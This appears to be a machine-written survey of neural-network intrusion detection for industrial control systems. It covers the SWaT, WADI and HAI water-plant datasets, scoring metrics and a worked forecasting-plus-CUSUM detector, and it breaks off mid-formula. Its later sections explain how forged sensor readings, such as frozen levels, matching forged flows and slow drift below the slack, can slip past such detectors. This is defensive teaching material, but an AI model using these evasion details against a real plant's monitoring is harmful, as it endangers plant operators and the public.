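# Neural-network intrusion detection for industrial control systems and its reliability against novel attacks

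## Control systems, intrusion detectors and what neural networks add

An industrial control system (ICS) consists of the computers, controllers, sensors and actuators that run a physical process such as water treatment, gas distribution or power generation. Operational technology (OT) is a wider term for any hardware or software that monitors or controls physical equipment, as opposed to the information technology (IT) of an office. An intrusion detector monitors an ICS for signs of tampering and alerts staff when it finds them. Many recent detectors use neural networks, which are mathematical models with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers that a training procedure tunes on recorded data.

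Much of the interest in neural-network detectors comes from the hope that they will catch novel attacks, meaning types absent from the data used to train or tune the detector. Control systems need this more than office networks do. Wolsing (2026), in *On the Generalizability and Transferability of Industrial Intrusion Detection Research*, points out that office malware can exploit one flaw on millions of machines because they run the same software, whereas an attacker who wants to damage a plant usually has to study that plant and design the attack for it. A description of one attack is therefore of limited help in detecting another.

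### One control loop and where to tap it

The smallest working unit of an ICS is the control loop, described in the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US standards institute. A sensor measures a physical quantity, a controller compares the measurement with a target and calculates a correction, and an actuator, such as a valve or motor, makes the correction.

Wolsing's running example is a water tank from SWaT, a water-treatment testbed in Singapore. A level meter measures the height of the water in millimetres. A motorised valve lets water in, a pump sends it to the next stage (with a second pump in reserve), and each pipe has a flow meter. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a small rugged computer, reads the sensors and drives the valve and pumps. The PLC opens the valve when the level drops too low and closes it once the tank has filled far enough.

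Physics ties these readings together. If h is the water level, q_in and q_out are the flows in the two pipes and A is the area of the tank's floor, then

dh/dt = (q_in − q_out) / A

so the level must rise whenever more water enters than leaves. A rule of this sort, which always holds in normal operation, is an invariant, and a detector can check it. Suppose an attacker forges the level reading so that it stays constantly low. The PLC keeps the valve open and the tank eventually overflows. At first sight, Wolsing notes, the episode looks like a broken level meter. The flow readings do not fit the level, though: water is coming in faster than it leaves, and the reported level stands still.

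Operators follow the process on a screen called the human-machine interface. Its values come from the SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) layer, which staff use to monitor and control a plant or a network of sites. In one of NIST's example layouts, the control centre polls its field devices at fixed intervals, such as every 5 or 60 seconds. A database called the historian records sensor readings and actuator states over time. Real plants contain many control loops. In *From Power to Water*, Ortiz, Rosso and colleagues (2024) captured the network traffic of a wastewater plant that serves about 650,000 people in an American city. Its control system had 58 PLCs, 16 other field devices, two SCADA servers, one historian and 15 operator stations, and it produced 71 million packets in a little over 24 hours, or roughly 800 a second.

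A detector can run on the PLC itself. Wolsing cites one that times each cycle of the PLC's program and raises an alarm if the timing changes, as it might after someone has altered the code. However, PLCs have little spare memory or computing power and must meet real-time deadlines, so this is hard to put into practice.

The historian is more convenient because it stores process data as named readings in physical units, with one set per time step. But it holds only a sample of them. Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *Recovering Process Variables from Industrial Network Traffic via Search-Based Optimization* that in SWaT, over 95 percent of the messages containing process values stay at the controller level and never appear in the supervisory records. An attacker can exploit this gap by replaying harmless-looking values to the operators' side while the controllers exchange manipulated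 ones.

Network traffic offers the fuller view. A switch can send the detector a copy of each packet without adding requests to the controllers, whereas getting more frequent data from the historian would mean polling them more often. But the packets are hard to interpret. Modbus, a common industrial protocol, carries raw memory contents with no indication of what the bytes mean, and the plant's own documentation may be missing or out of date. Sheng and colleagues estimated that one 129-byte message containing only a few process values could be divided into fields in about 10³⁸ ways. Their program searches for a plausible division and compares the result with the historian's records. When they fed the recovered values to existing detectors in four attack scenarios, F1 (a score between 0 and 1, defined below) rose by 0.84 in the best case. The method does not work on encrypted traffic.

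### Old equipment, regular traffic

Offices usually deal with a known software flaw by installing a patch, but industrial plants are slow to do so. According to NIST, office components last three to five years and operational technology (OT) lasts 10 to 15 years or more. Wolsing puts the upper end at 30. The vendor and the plant's operator must both test an update before installation, and the owner must schedule the outage days or weeks ahead. Some machines run operating systems that vendors no longer patch. A device may also lack the memory for an added security product, and a vendor may withdraw support from a customer who installs third-party software without approval. A login prompt can also delay an operator during an emergency.

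A passive detector avoids most of these problems. It works from copies of network traffic, changes nothing on the PLCs and cannot by itself stop a pump. Wolsing warns that automatically blocking suspicious traffic in a plant may do more harm than the suspected attack, which is a good argument for keeping the detector passive.

The other attraction is that control traffic is predictable, which makes a burst of extra packets easy to spot. A SCADA server requests the same values from the same PLCs at the same intervals, day and night, whereas office traffic depends on what employees are doing. Lenz, Raab and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Holistic Intrusion Detection in ICS*, measured this regularity in a simulated control system. On two wired links the gap between packets averaged 46.06 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 0.37, and on a third it averaged 100 milliseconds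 with a standard deviation of 0.02.

This regularity has limits. When Lenz and colleagues ran the same process over a wireless channel with heavy interference, the average gap on the first link hardly changed, but its standard deviation quadrupled to 1.47 milliseconds. A detector that relies on timing cannot distinguish a bad radio channel from an attack. Markman, Wool and Cardenas (2018), in *Temporal Phase Shifts in SCADA Networks*, had earlier found that traffic between PLCs and the SCADA server is highly periodic but often shifts sharply between phases with different patterns, which existing models handled badly. Ortiz and colleagues caution that emulated power grids tend to produce simpler and more regular patterns than real ones, so a detector's good score on a testbed may partly reflect the simpler traffic.

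### Signatures, normal behaviour and a promise

Detectors for office networks mostly work by signature. Analysts describe known attacks, for instance as a particular sequence of packets, and the software raises an alarm when it finds a match. *A False Sense of Security?* (Kus, Wolsing and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this with anomaly detection, which models the system's expected behaviour and treats any departure from it as a possible intrusion. Signatures detect only attacks that analysts have already described. They also suit control systems poorly, because an attack may consist entirely of legitimate packets. Wolsing gives the example of a command to close the flood gate of a dam, which is harmless for most of the year but dangerous in the flooding season.

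Machine learning makes the two approaches hard to tell apart, so it is more useful to distinguish detectors by their training data. A supervised detector trains on labelled examples of both normal operation and attacks. A normal-only detector trains on normal operation alone and flags departures from it. Supervision helps a great deal with attacks that resemble the examples, and Kus and colleagues note that normal-only detectors generally detect less and raise more false alarms. But a supervised network's inner workings are opaque, so its designers cannot easily tell whether it has learned what normal operation looks like or only the signatures of the attacks in its training set. Schuster and König (2024), in *No Need for Details*, object that numerous papers use the term "anomaly detection" for detectors that also trained on attacks.

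Attacks to train on are also scarce, because few realistic ones are on record and an operator can hardly stage new ones in a plant that runs around the clock. Schuster and König conclude that training on normal traffic alone is the only practical approach for OT. They have an interest in that conclusion because their own detector works this way, but Wolsing describes the same shortage. Of the 27 earlier traffic-based detectors that Schuster and König reviewed, 19 were trained only on normal traffic. Only five of those 19 had results on public datasets, so it is difficult to say how well the approach works in general.

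They are equally firm that a detector should take network traffic as its input rather than process data. An attack shows up in process data only after it has disturbed the process, and perhaps damaged it, whereas traffic may reveal the intruder earlier. They add that most sites lack a historian with enough well-structured data, and that vendors' warranty terms prevent operators from setting one up. They cite only their own years of fieldwork as evidence for this. The wastewater plant that Ortiz and colleagues studied did have a historian, and NIST includes one in its general picture of a control centre, but a site with a historian may still lack months of clean records.

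Process data, such as the level of a tank, show the physical effect of an attack whatever route the attacker took. They can reveal a well-formed command that opens a valve at the wrong moment and overfills the tank, even if the command looks normal in the network traffic. But if an attacker floods the network with packets and the tank level doesn't change, a detector that reads only process data misses the attack.

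The main promise of normal-only detection is that a model of normal behaviour will catch attacks nobody has seen, since it needs no knowledge of attacks. This assumes that every attack looks abnormal in the data the detector receives and that everything abnormal is worth an alarm.

Wolsing describes normal behaviour, faults and malicious behaviour as overlapping. Reprogramming a PLC is normal when an engineer does it to improve the process, but an attack when malware does it. A worn sensor can produce the same readings that an attacker might forge. Training data also cover only part of normal behaviour. A recording of a week or two will not contain every start-up, repair and season, and whatever it lacks is liable to set off an alarm later. Operators may welcome an alarm about a failing sensor, but they are unlikely to want one for every planned repair.

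### What the neural network contributes

An engineer can write down the tank equation in a minute, but describing the behaviour of a whole plant takes far longer, and the description applies only to that plant. Schuster and König argue that control traffic, though more regular than office traffic, still varies too much for hand-written rules, which become too numerous to manage as the monitored traffic grows. Training a neural network replaces writing these equations and rules by hand. A network trained only on normal operation takes in sensor readings and estimates what they should be. The difference between the estimate and the actual readings is the residual. When a score computed from the residuals exceeds a chosen threshold, the detector raises an alarm.

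Autoencoders and recurrent networks are common designs in this field. An autoencoder compresses a set of readings into a much shorter list of numbers, then reconstructs the readings from that list. After training on normal data, it reconstructs familiar combinations of readings well and, its designers hope, unfamiliar ones badly. A recurrent network processes readings in time order and carries a running summary of the past from each step to the next. In the best-known version, long short-term memory (LSTM), gates control what the summary keeps and drops, so events much earlier in the sequence can still affect the prediction of the next reading.

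A convolutional network slides small filters along a stretch of data. Each filter responds to one short pattern wherever it occurs, such as a level that starts to climb just after a valve opens. A graph network treats each sensor and actuator as a node, links those that appear to influence one another, and estimates each node's reading using data from its neighbours. Designers often combine these networks, and also use them in supervised detectors, which output a probability of attack instead of an estimated reading.

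Larger or more complex models are not always better detectors. Lenz and colleagues tried a large language model on the SWaT data. A machine with 96 gigabytes of graphics memory could not handle the complete process, and on individual sub-processes the model raised alarms almost constantly, except on one where the readings vary little. Wolsing argues that the field has favoured complex methods with little justification, when much simpler detectors can perform equally well.

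### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

Comparisons of this kind depend on the scoring method. Researchers run the detector on data in which each sample, typically one second of readings or one packet, is labelled as part of an attack or not, and then compare the detector's alarms with the labels. The table shows invented counts for 10,000 samples, of which 100 belong to attacks.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
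|---|---|---|---|
| Attack samples | 80 true positives (TP) | 20 false negatives (FN) | 100 |
| Normal samples | 99 false positives (FP) | 9,801 true negatives (TN) | 9,900 |

Precision is the share of alarms that are real, TP / (TP + FP), here 80 out of 179 or 0.45. Recall is the share of attack samples caught, TP / (TP + FN), here 0.80. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), here 0.57. The harmonic mean stays near the lower of the two values, so high recall alone does not give a good F1. A detector that flagged all 10,000 samples would have a recall of 1 but an F1 of about 0.02.

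The false-positive rate is the share of normal samples that the detector wrongly flags, FP / (FP + TN), here 99 out of 9,900, or 1 percent. Even at this rate, more than half of the alarms are false because normal samples outnumber attack samples by 99 to 1. Precision therefore depends on how common attacks are in the test data. If attacks made up half of the samples, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of 0.99. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but usually increases the number of missed attacks.

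All these figures are based on samples, not attacks. An attack that lasts for hours supplies thousands of samples, so detecting it can outweigh missing several short attacks.

Accuracy, the share of all samples that the detector classifies correctly, is the easiest measure to understand and the most misleading here. The detector in the table has an accuracy of 98.8 percent, but one that never raised an alarm would score 99.0 percent while detecting no attacks. A similar result occurred when Lenz and colleagues compared several ways of sorting continuous sensor values into bins for a detector that needs discrete inputs. With one of them, the detector reached an accuracy of 0.77 and a recall that rounds to 0.00. It raised hardly any alarms, so the 0.77 is little more than the share of normal samples in the test data.

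## The SWaT water-treatment testbed and its data

Researchers test most detectors for process data on a few public datasets. The best known comes from Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), the Singapore testbed whose first tank served as the example above. iTrust, a cybersecurity research centre at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, built the plant for security experiments. *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment* (Goh, Adepu and colleagues, 2017) describes the plant and the data recorded there starting in December 2015.

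### Six stages and 51 signals

SWaT is a small working plant that produces about 19 litres of filtered water a minute. It has six stages. The first stores raw water in a tank. The second tests the water and doses it with chemicals, the third filters it through fine membranes (ultrafiltration), and the fourth destroys leftover chlorine with ultraviolet light. The fifth removes inorganic impurities by reverse osmosis. The sixth stores the clean water and contains the pump that washes the ultrafiltration membranes.

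Each stage has its own PLC. One network links the PLCs to their sensors and actuators, and a second links all six PLCs to the SCADA workstation. The historian stores 51 values every second, from 25 sensors and 26 actuators. The first digit in each sensor or actuator name is the stage number, so LIT-101 is a level transmitter in the first stage and P-101 is a pump in the same stage.

Some of the 51 signals carry little information. Goh and colleagues list one pump that did not exist yet and another that was not used during the recording, and several more are backups. *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) reports that 14 pump signals never change in the training data. A detector trained only on normal data may therefore flag a backup pump's first start, whether or not it is part of an attack.

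### Eleven days of recording

*Using datasets from industrial control systems for cyber security research and education* (Lin, Verwer and colleagues, 2020) reports that the recording ran from 4 p.m. on 22 December 2015 to 3 p.m. on 2 January 2016. The recording contains 946,722 rows, one per second. The plant ran normally for seven days, and the researchers launched 36 attacks during the remaining four. They also logged network traffic, though most later work uses the process data.

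The team chose to start from empty tanks, so the "normal" data begin with the five to six hours the plant took to fill. According to the dataset's web page, iTrust's *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)*, recording began while the storage tank was still draining. During those first 30 minutes, the tank's level changes although no water flows in or out through the metered pipes, which contradicts the tank equation. iTrust later released a second version without those 30 minutes.

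Researchers usually train normal-only detectors on the seven-day file and test them on the four-day file. *DKD-KAN* (2026) counts 449,919 rows in the test file, of which 54,621 (12.14 percent) are labeled as attacks. The training file contains no attacks, so researchers building supervised detectors have to split the four-day file into training and test data. A random split can put different seconds of the same attack into both.

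### Choosing and staging the attacks

iTrust's own researchers carried out the attacks. They started from a model that lists an attacker's possible intentions, the sensors and actuators that could be targets, and the plant's state before and after an attack. The possible combinations are practically endless, so the researchers selected 36 attacks. Twenty-six targeted a single point, four targeted several points within one stage, and six targeted points across stages. Some attacks lasted ten minutes and were followed by a ten-minute pause. In other cases, the team let the plant settle before starting the next attack.

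Goh and colleagues assumed that the intruder already had access to the control network. They altered messages between the SCADA system and the PLCs, so that controllers acted on false readings. The data therefore contain no earlier steps, such as a stolen password or a move from the office network into the plant. This omission is common. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues, 2026) reviews 83 control-system datasets, of which 85.5 percent concentrate on the late stage, when an attacker disrupts the process, and only 8.4 percent follow an attack from IT into OT.

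One attack aimed to make the first tank overflow. For 12 minutes the attackers kept the tank's outlet pump off and held the reported level at a false 700 millimetres. The attack visibly disrupted the level's regular rise and fall, and the readings took nearly two hours to settle.

Another attack was meant to run the third stage's tank dry and damage a pump. The attackers raised the reported level to 1,100 millimetres for seven minutes. The PLC pumped water onward in response to the apparent surplus, and the real level fell below its low mark. With more time, the tank would have emptied and the plant's output would have stopped. A detector could look for a mismatch between a high reported level and a pump that is draining the tank.

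Other attacks had less effect on the recorded data. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (Nijsse, Su and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit in which physical rules derived automatically from SWaT data flagged only 13 to 16 of the 36 attacks. Such rules miss attacks that affect a stage without the relevant meters or change the readings by no more than their usual noise.

### What the labels mark

During the recording, staff logged the start, end, target, false value and intended effect of every attack. They then labelled the data by hand, marking every second between the start and end of an attack as "attack" and all others as "normal". Such records are an advantage of using a testbed. Goh and colleagues argue that in an operating plant, researchers could only assume that a given disturbance was a fault or an attack.

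The labels record when the attackers were active, which often differs from when the plant was disturbed. In the overflow attack, they cover 12 minutes of a disturbance that lasted nearly two hours. Alarms raised during the recovery count as false even though the readings are abnormal. Turrin, Erba and colleagues (2020), in *A Statistical Analysis Framework for ICS Process Datasets*, suggest resetting the plant after each attack or adding a third label for an unstable system. Some attacks also take minutes to affect the readings, so a detector that raises alarms only after the readings change loses recall.

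*An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* reports two more problems. The start and end of one labelled attack match no entry in iTrust's published list. Another attack is so long that catching or missing it biases any detector's score, so the evaluation shortens it to 550 seconds, the average length. If the other 35 attacks average 550 seconds, they account for about 19,000 of the 54,621 attack seconds. That leaves about 35,000 seconds, or almost ten hours, for the long attack, so nearly two-thirds of a detector's recall on SWaT may depend on it. Goh and colleagues, however, wrote that attacks lasted up to an hour.

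### WADI and HAI

iTrust's second water testbed, Water Distribution (WADI), imitates the network that delivers water to customers. It has two elevated reservoirs, six consumer tanks, a return tank and three PLCs. iTrust's *Water Distribution (WaDi)* describes 14 days of normal operation followed by two days with 15 attacks, which the centre's researchers again derived from their own attack models.

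*HAI 1.0* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) describes the South Korean HAI testbed, which joins a boiler, a turbine and a water-treatment unit through a hardware-in-the-loop simulator, so that the real equipment exchanges signals with a simulated system while both run. The simulation covers steam-turbine generation and pumped-storage hydropower. Yun (2021), a member of the team, explained that the simulation was meant to make the signals more strongly correlated, not to produce precise results. Software operates the testbed, changes targets within the normal range and runs the attack scenarios, so the team can repeat them with little labour.

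The table uses the 2022 release of HAI, as listed in the project's repository, *HAI (HIL-based Augmented ICS) Security Dataset* (icsdataset). The attack shares come from *System-Aware Contextual Digital Twin for ICS Anomaly Diagnosis* (Woo, Kim and colleagues, 2026).

| | SWaT (2015) | WADI | HAI (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variables | 51 | 123 | 86 |
| Normal operation | 7 days | 14 days | 279 hours |
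| Period with attacks | 4 days | 2 days | 100 hours |
| Number of attacks | 36 | 15 | 58 |
| Attack share of test samples | 12.14% | 5.78% | 4.00% |

Other sources give different numbers. iTrust's web page lists 41 attacks on SWaT, and Nijsse and colleagues report 35. For WADI, Nijsse and colleagues report 127 variables, while Turrin and colleagues report 103 sensors and actuators. HAI grew from 59 variables and 38 attacks in 2020 to 78 variables and 50 attacks in 2021, before reaching the figures in the table. Woo and colleagues report 86 variables and 50 attacks for HAI, which matches no single release in the repository.

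Some of these differences affect results. In 2019 iTrust reissued WADI without the periods when the plant was unstable, and corrected the dates in its list of attacks. The new version has about 35 percent fewer rows. The training data also have a gap of roughly 73 hours, according to dataset notes on Ecosyste.ms, an index of scientific software. Researchers also change the data themselves. For example, *Knowledge-Assisted Multi-Graph Dependency Learning for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) uses only about a tenth as many SWaT rows as the original files contain. Two scores on WADI or SWaT are comparable only if both papers state which release they used and how they prepared the data.

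The attacks in SWaT also differ in character from those in WADI and HAI. In *Between Zeros and Ones*, Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues (2026) cut the recordings into windows of 60 samples and measured drift, spikes, oscillation, repetition and switching in each. Frozen readings were typical of SWaT's attack windows, whereas WADI's mostly showed repetition and HAI's showed sustained drift and oscillation. They checked their method on only 60 windows, which they labelled themselves, so the categories are rough. Even so, a detector that does well on SWaT may only be good at detecting frozen readings.

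### A plant that changed between training and test

A normal-only detector relies on normal operation staying much the same after training. Turrin and colleagues tested this by removing the attack rows from SWaT's four-day file and comparing what was left with the seven normal days. For each sensor they calculated the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic,

D = max |F_train(x) − F_test(x)|

where F(x) is the share of readings at or below x, and the maximum is taken over all values of x. D is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. They counted a sensor as stable if D was below 0.20 and the difference was not statistically significant.

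Only 6 of SWaT's 25 sensors passed, compared with 69 of 84 in WADI. The actuators also behaved differently. Only 53 percent of the combinations of valve and pump states in SWaT's four-day file had occurred during the seven normal days. Slow recovery from attacks may partly explain this, because rows recorded during recovery are labeled normal.

The result is more false alarms, which *DAICS* (2020) describes for both SWaT and WADI. Researchers are still working on this problem; *CANDI* (2026), for example, adapts detectors after training and is tested on SWaT.

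Turrin and colleagues advise designers to compare the training and test data and consider dropping sensors whose distributions differ. *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (2019) had already recommended this. Choosing sensors this way improves results on the benchmark, but a detector would lose that advantage in a real plant, because the operator installing it has no future readings to compare. The 2019 paper also suggests comparing the first half of the training data with the second, which an operator could do.

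Later SWaT recordings differ from the 2015 data. When Turrin and colleagues compared the normal runs of 2015 and 2017, only 2 of the 25 sensors passed the comparison. By 2020 the plant had 18 new sensors and 6 new actuators. Since one testbed changed this much in five years, success on the 2015 data hardly proves that a detector will work at other plants.

### Familiar attacks, restricted copies

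By 4 June 2026, about 541 publications had used SWaT and 194 had used WADI, according to a Google Scholar search reported in iTrust's *Impact of datasets*. Most work on SWaT still uses the 2015 version, and iTrust supplies a description of every attack. Even if a detector trains only on normal data, its designers can adjust the threshold, the choice of sensors and the length of the time window until it catches the attacks they know. After ten years of work on the same 36 attacks, a good result on them is weak evidence that a detector would catch a novel one.

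Many of the attacks are also easy to detect. *Modeling Normal Is All You Need* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) cites research showing that in SWaT and WADI, individual sensors deviate at almost every moment of an attack. A simple limit on one sensor can therefore detect many of these attacks, so the datasets provide little test of whether a network can learn how sensors depend on each other.

The SWaT data is free, but iTrust's *Terms of usage of datasets* require every new user to submit a request and forbid recipients from passing the data on, publicly or privately. A researcher who repairs a faulty label can therefore describe the repair but cannot publish the repaired file, so others have to repeat the work. The request requirement also means that TimeSeAD, a software library for benchmarking detectors, cannot download SWaT automatically. iTrust stopped answering questions about the data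 in July 2022. The HAI dataset has an open licence that permits redistribution.

### Why researchers still use them, and what might replace them

Few alternatives to SWaT combine a working physical process, weeks of data and labelled attacks. Lin and colleagues note that plant owners are often reluctant to share recordings because they worry about safety and privacy. Only 15.7 percent of the datasets reviewed by Kampourakis and colleagues came from operational sources. Building a testbed is expensive. Researchers also have reason to keep using SWaT because they need older scores to compare a new detector with, and most of those are on SWaT. Nijsse and colleagues were still using SWaT and WADI in September 2026.

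iTrust has added recordings of its own, including data from exercises in which outside teams attacked SWaT. In December 2023 it ran SWaT and WADI for 105 hours, with the two plants connected for the last 100, and released 764 gigabytes of network traffic along with the historian data. There were no attacks, so the recording can show how often a detector raises false alarms but not what it catches.

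HAI is the most established alternative from outside iTrust, and its developers deliberately made the attacks in the 2022 release harder to detect. *A Roadmap to Available ICS Datasets and Testbeds for Cybersecurity Research* (2026) lists a newer dataset from PNNL, a US national laboratory, but that dataset also builds on the HAI testbed and so doesn't cover a different plant. The roadmap also includes a railway dataset, but it comes from a simulation.

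*ProvICS* (2026) takes a different approach to the missing early steps of an attack by combining physical readings and Modbus traffic with provenance records, which trace how programs, files and network connections on a computer affect one another. These records can show an intruder moving between machines before any valve or pump behaves oddly. The dataset contains 48 hours of normal operation and 22 hours of attacks. It covers more kinds of data than SWaT but has less than a third as much normal operation to learn from.

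## Building a neural detector for a water plant, step by step

iTrust has also built detectors to protect SWaT. *AICrit* (2023) describes one of the same name, which forecasts each sensor's next reading and raises an alarm when the real readings stray too far from the forecasts. Its model of LIT-101, the level meter on the first tank, is simple enough to follow from the raw data to the alarm.

### Preparing the readings

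Designers first remove training data that misrepresents normal operation. Kravchik and Shabtai (2018), in *Detecting Cyberattacks in Industrial Control Systems Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, dropped the first 16,000 seconds of SWaT's normal recording because the plant had not yet settled. Deng and Hooi (2021), in *Graph Neural Network-Based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series*, dropped the first six hours and replaced every ten readings with their median. Taking medians speeds up training and removes brief glitches, but it can also remove a forged reading that lasts less than five seconds.

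Zhang, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *ISTGPT*, fill gaps in the data by linear interpolation and smooth the rest with a moving average, reasoning that attacks last longer than noise. That holds for SWaT, where the shortest attack lasts 100 seconds, but attacks elsewhere could be shorter.

The readings also come in different units. A tank level runs to hundreds of millimetres, while a pump's state is a small whole number, so without scaling the errors in the level would swamp all the others. Kravchik and Shabtai scale every signal to a range from 0 to 1:

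x′ = (x − x_min) / (x_max − x_min)

where x_min and x_max are the lowest and highest values in the training data. If the level stayed between 500 and 800 mm during training, a later reading of 1,100 mm becomes 2.0, far outside anything the network has seen.

The data used to scale a detector's inputs can decide how well it scores. In *Anomaly Detection for a Water Treatment System Using Unsupervised Machine Learning*, Inoue, Yamagata and colleagues (2017) compared an LSTM with a one-class support vector machine (SVM), an older method that draws a boundary around normal data. When they scaled the test data by the mean and variance of the training data, the SVM's F1 was 0.2 to 0.3. When they used the test data's own mean and variance, it reached almost 0.8, and they kept that version. A live detector cannot scale its inputs this way, because the mean and variance of a four-day recording are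 not known until the recording ends.

Next, a sliding window cuts the recording into overlapping stretches of equal length, each paired with the reading that follows it. SWaT's normal recording has 480,800 rows after Kravchik and Shabtai's trimming, so a 60-second window gives 480,740 training examples. But neighbouring windows share 59 of their 60 readings, so the data contain far fewer separate fillings of the tank than training examples.

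Window lengths vary a lot. Deng and Hooi use five ten-second readings, or 50 seconds. Zhang and colleagues compare each signal with delayed copies of itself to estimate how long the plant takes to repeat its cycle, and make the window at least that long. A detector with a shorter window may miss a tank that is taking too long to fill.

### Two models of one tank level

AICrit's designers modelled LIT-101 in two ways. One model is an LSTM that forecasts the level from its own past:

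x̂(t+1) = f(x(t), x(t−1), …, x(t−n))

where x(t) is the reported level at time t and x̂(t+1) is the forecast for the next time step. The other is a network that also takes the inflow q_in from flow meter FIT-101 and the outflow q_out from FIT-201:

x̂(t+1) = g(x(t), q_in(t), q_out(t))

*AICrit* calls this flow network physics-based, but the physics enters only through the choice of inputs. The network doesn't contain the tank equation, so it has to learn the relation between the inputs during training.

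Training adjusts either network's weights to make the mean squared error on normal data as small as possible:

ε = (1/n) Σ (x(t) − x̂(t))²

Because the errors are squared, one error of 10 mm counts as much as a hundred errors of 1 mm. An automatic search selects the hyperparameters, settings that training does not adjust, such as the number of layers.

Designers often hold back part of the normal data and stop training when the error on that part stops falling. Inoue and colleagues found that the error on the day they held back was lowest after about 13 passes through the training data, but the network at that point detected attacks much less well than networks with more training, so they chose one with 58 passes. Better forecasting therefore does not always mean better detection, and they could discover this only because they had attacks to test on.

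The two LIT-101 models should react differently if an attacker freezes the reported level while water pours into the tank. The LSTM's window soon contains only the frozen value, so the model predicts a flat level and its residual shrinks to almost nothing. The flow network still receives readings that show more water entering than leaving, so it keeps forecasting a rise and its residual remains. However, an attacker who also forged the flow readings to match the frozen level could fool both models.

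### From residual to alarm

The residual r(t) = x(t) − x̂(t) is never exactly zero, even in normal operation. If the detector raised an alarm whenever a single residual exceeded 10 mm, it would miss a smaller error that lasted for minutes. A much lower limit would make it react to every ripple in the tank. AICrit therefore adds up residuals over time using a method called the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. In simplified form, the rule is

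S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + |r(t)| − b)

The slack b is the size of error that the designers accept as normal. The sum S grows while the residual exceeds b, shrinks while the residual is smaller, and never falls below zero. The detector raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h.

If the slack b is 2 mm, the threshold h is 60 mm, and a false reading leaves a residual of 5 mm every second, the sum grows by 5 − 2 = 3 mm each second. After 20 seconds it equals the threshold but does not exceed it. After 21 seconds it is 63 mm, and the detector raises the alarm. In general, a constant residual r takes slightly more than h / (r − b) seconds to trigger an alarm, and a residual no larger than b never does.

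The table shows the effect of other settings. It also includes a harmless disturbance, perhaps from a pump starting up, that leaves a residual of 7 mm for 11 seconds.

| Slack b | Threshold h | Delay before the alarm on the false reading | Highest sum in the harmless disturbance | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mm | 60 mm | 21 s | 55 mm | no |
| 1 mm | 60 mm | 16 s | 66 mm | yes |
| 4 mm | 60 mm | 61 s | 33 mm | no |
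| 2 mm | 30 mm | 11 s | 55 mm | yes |
| 2 mm | 120 mm | 41 s | 55 mm | no |

Halving the slack saves five seconds but causes a false alarm. The slack also determines how fast the sum falls after a disturbance. With a slack of 2 mm, a sum of 55 mm takes 28 seconds to return to zero even if the forecasts are perfect, and another disturbance during that time can push it over the threshold.

AICrit's full rule keeps two sums, one for readings above the forecast and one for readings below it. Ordinary noise then largely cancels out, whereas in the simplified rule every small deviation adds to the sum. Each sum's limit is the most extreme value it reached on normal data. This guarantees no false alarms on those data, but a single unusual hour in them makes the detector less sensitive.

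The worked example assumes that the residual persists, but with many forgeries it would not. The flow network starts each forecast from the latest reported level. If an attacker adds a constant 50 mm to the reading, the residual is about 50 mm for only one second, because the next forecast starts from the forged level. The sum jumps to 48 mm, then falls back without triggering an alarm.

If a forged level reading rises 1 mm per second faster than the actual water level, the residual is about 1 mm. This is below the slack, so the alarm never sounds, however far the reading drifts. With a slack of 0.2 mm, the alarm would sound after 76 seconds, but only a plant with very little noise can use a slack that small.

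A whole plant has many residuals in different units. AICrit keeps separate limits for each sensor, so it is clear which one triggered an alarm. Kravchik and Shabtai instead combine the signals into one score. They subtract each signal's average error from its current error, divide by the standard deviation and take the largest result across all signals. Their detector raises an alarm only if this score stays above a threshold for a minimum time. They also tried cumulative sums, but these gave worse results and needed two limits for each signal, while the combined score needs only two settings for the entire plant.

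Valves and pumps switch between a few fixed states, and AICrit checks them with a separate module that is not a neural network. A decision tree derives candidate rules from normal data, such as the level at which the first tank's inlet valve opens, and AICrit keeps the rule with the highest weight. When a rule is broken, operators get a readable message such as "MV301 is closed but P602 is running".

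A detector fits the plant only as it was during training. After staff replaced SWaT's ultrafiltration membranes, one pressure sensor's highest reading fell from 20 to about 0.06, and the designers retrained AICrit to avoid false alarms. An earlier network from the same group detected 99.29 percent of attacks on benchmark data, with a false-alarm rate of 0.002 percent, but only 1.3 percent on the running plant, with a false-alarm rate of 87.14 percent. *AICrit* attributes the worse performance to changes in the plant, ageing components and brief glitches. The AICrit detector, retrained shortly beforehand, did far better in a live exercise against independent attackers.

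### Autoencoders and convolutions

Most other neural detectors follow the same steps but estimate the normal readings with a different kind of network. An autoencoder compresses the current readings and then rebuilds them, instead of predicting future ones. Suppose the inputs are the valve state, inflow, pump state and outflow of the first tank. Two numbers are enough to describe the normal combinations, since an open valve means inflow and a running pump means outflow. If an attacker reports zero inflow while the valve is open, an autoencoder trained on normal readings cannot represent that combination with two numbers, so it rebuilds at least one reading wrongly.

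The compression must be tight enough that the network cannot simply copy its input, because it would then copy attacks too and the residual would disappear. Kravchik and Shabtai (2019), in *Efficient Cyber Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks*, describe another way to prevent copying, the denoising autoencoder, which receives readings with random noise added and has to recover the clean ones. A variational autoencoder adds a term to the loss that keeps the compressed numbers close to a standard bell curve, so that numbers drawn from that curve decode to plausible normal readings.

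Kravchik and Shabtai also report that principal component analysis (PCA), a linear compression method that long predates deep learning, scores well in many settings if the designers prepare the data and choose the sensors carefully. In Deng and Hooi's comparison, PCA reached an F1 of only 0.23 on SWaT. Much of that gap probably comes from the preparation, which suggests that some of the performance credited to neural networks also comes from the preparation steps.

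Each filter in a one-dimensional convolution is a short list of weights. In the form given by *Knowledge-Assisted Multi-Graph Dependency Learning for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection*, the output at time t is

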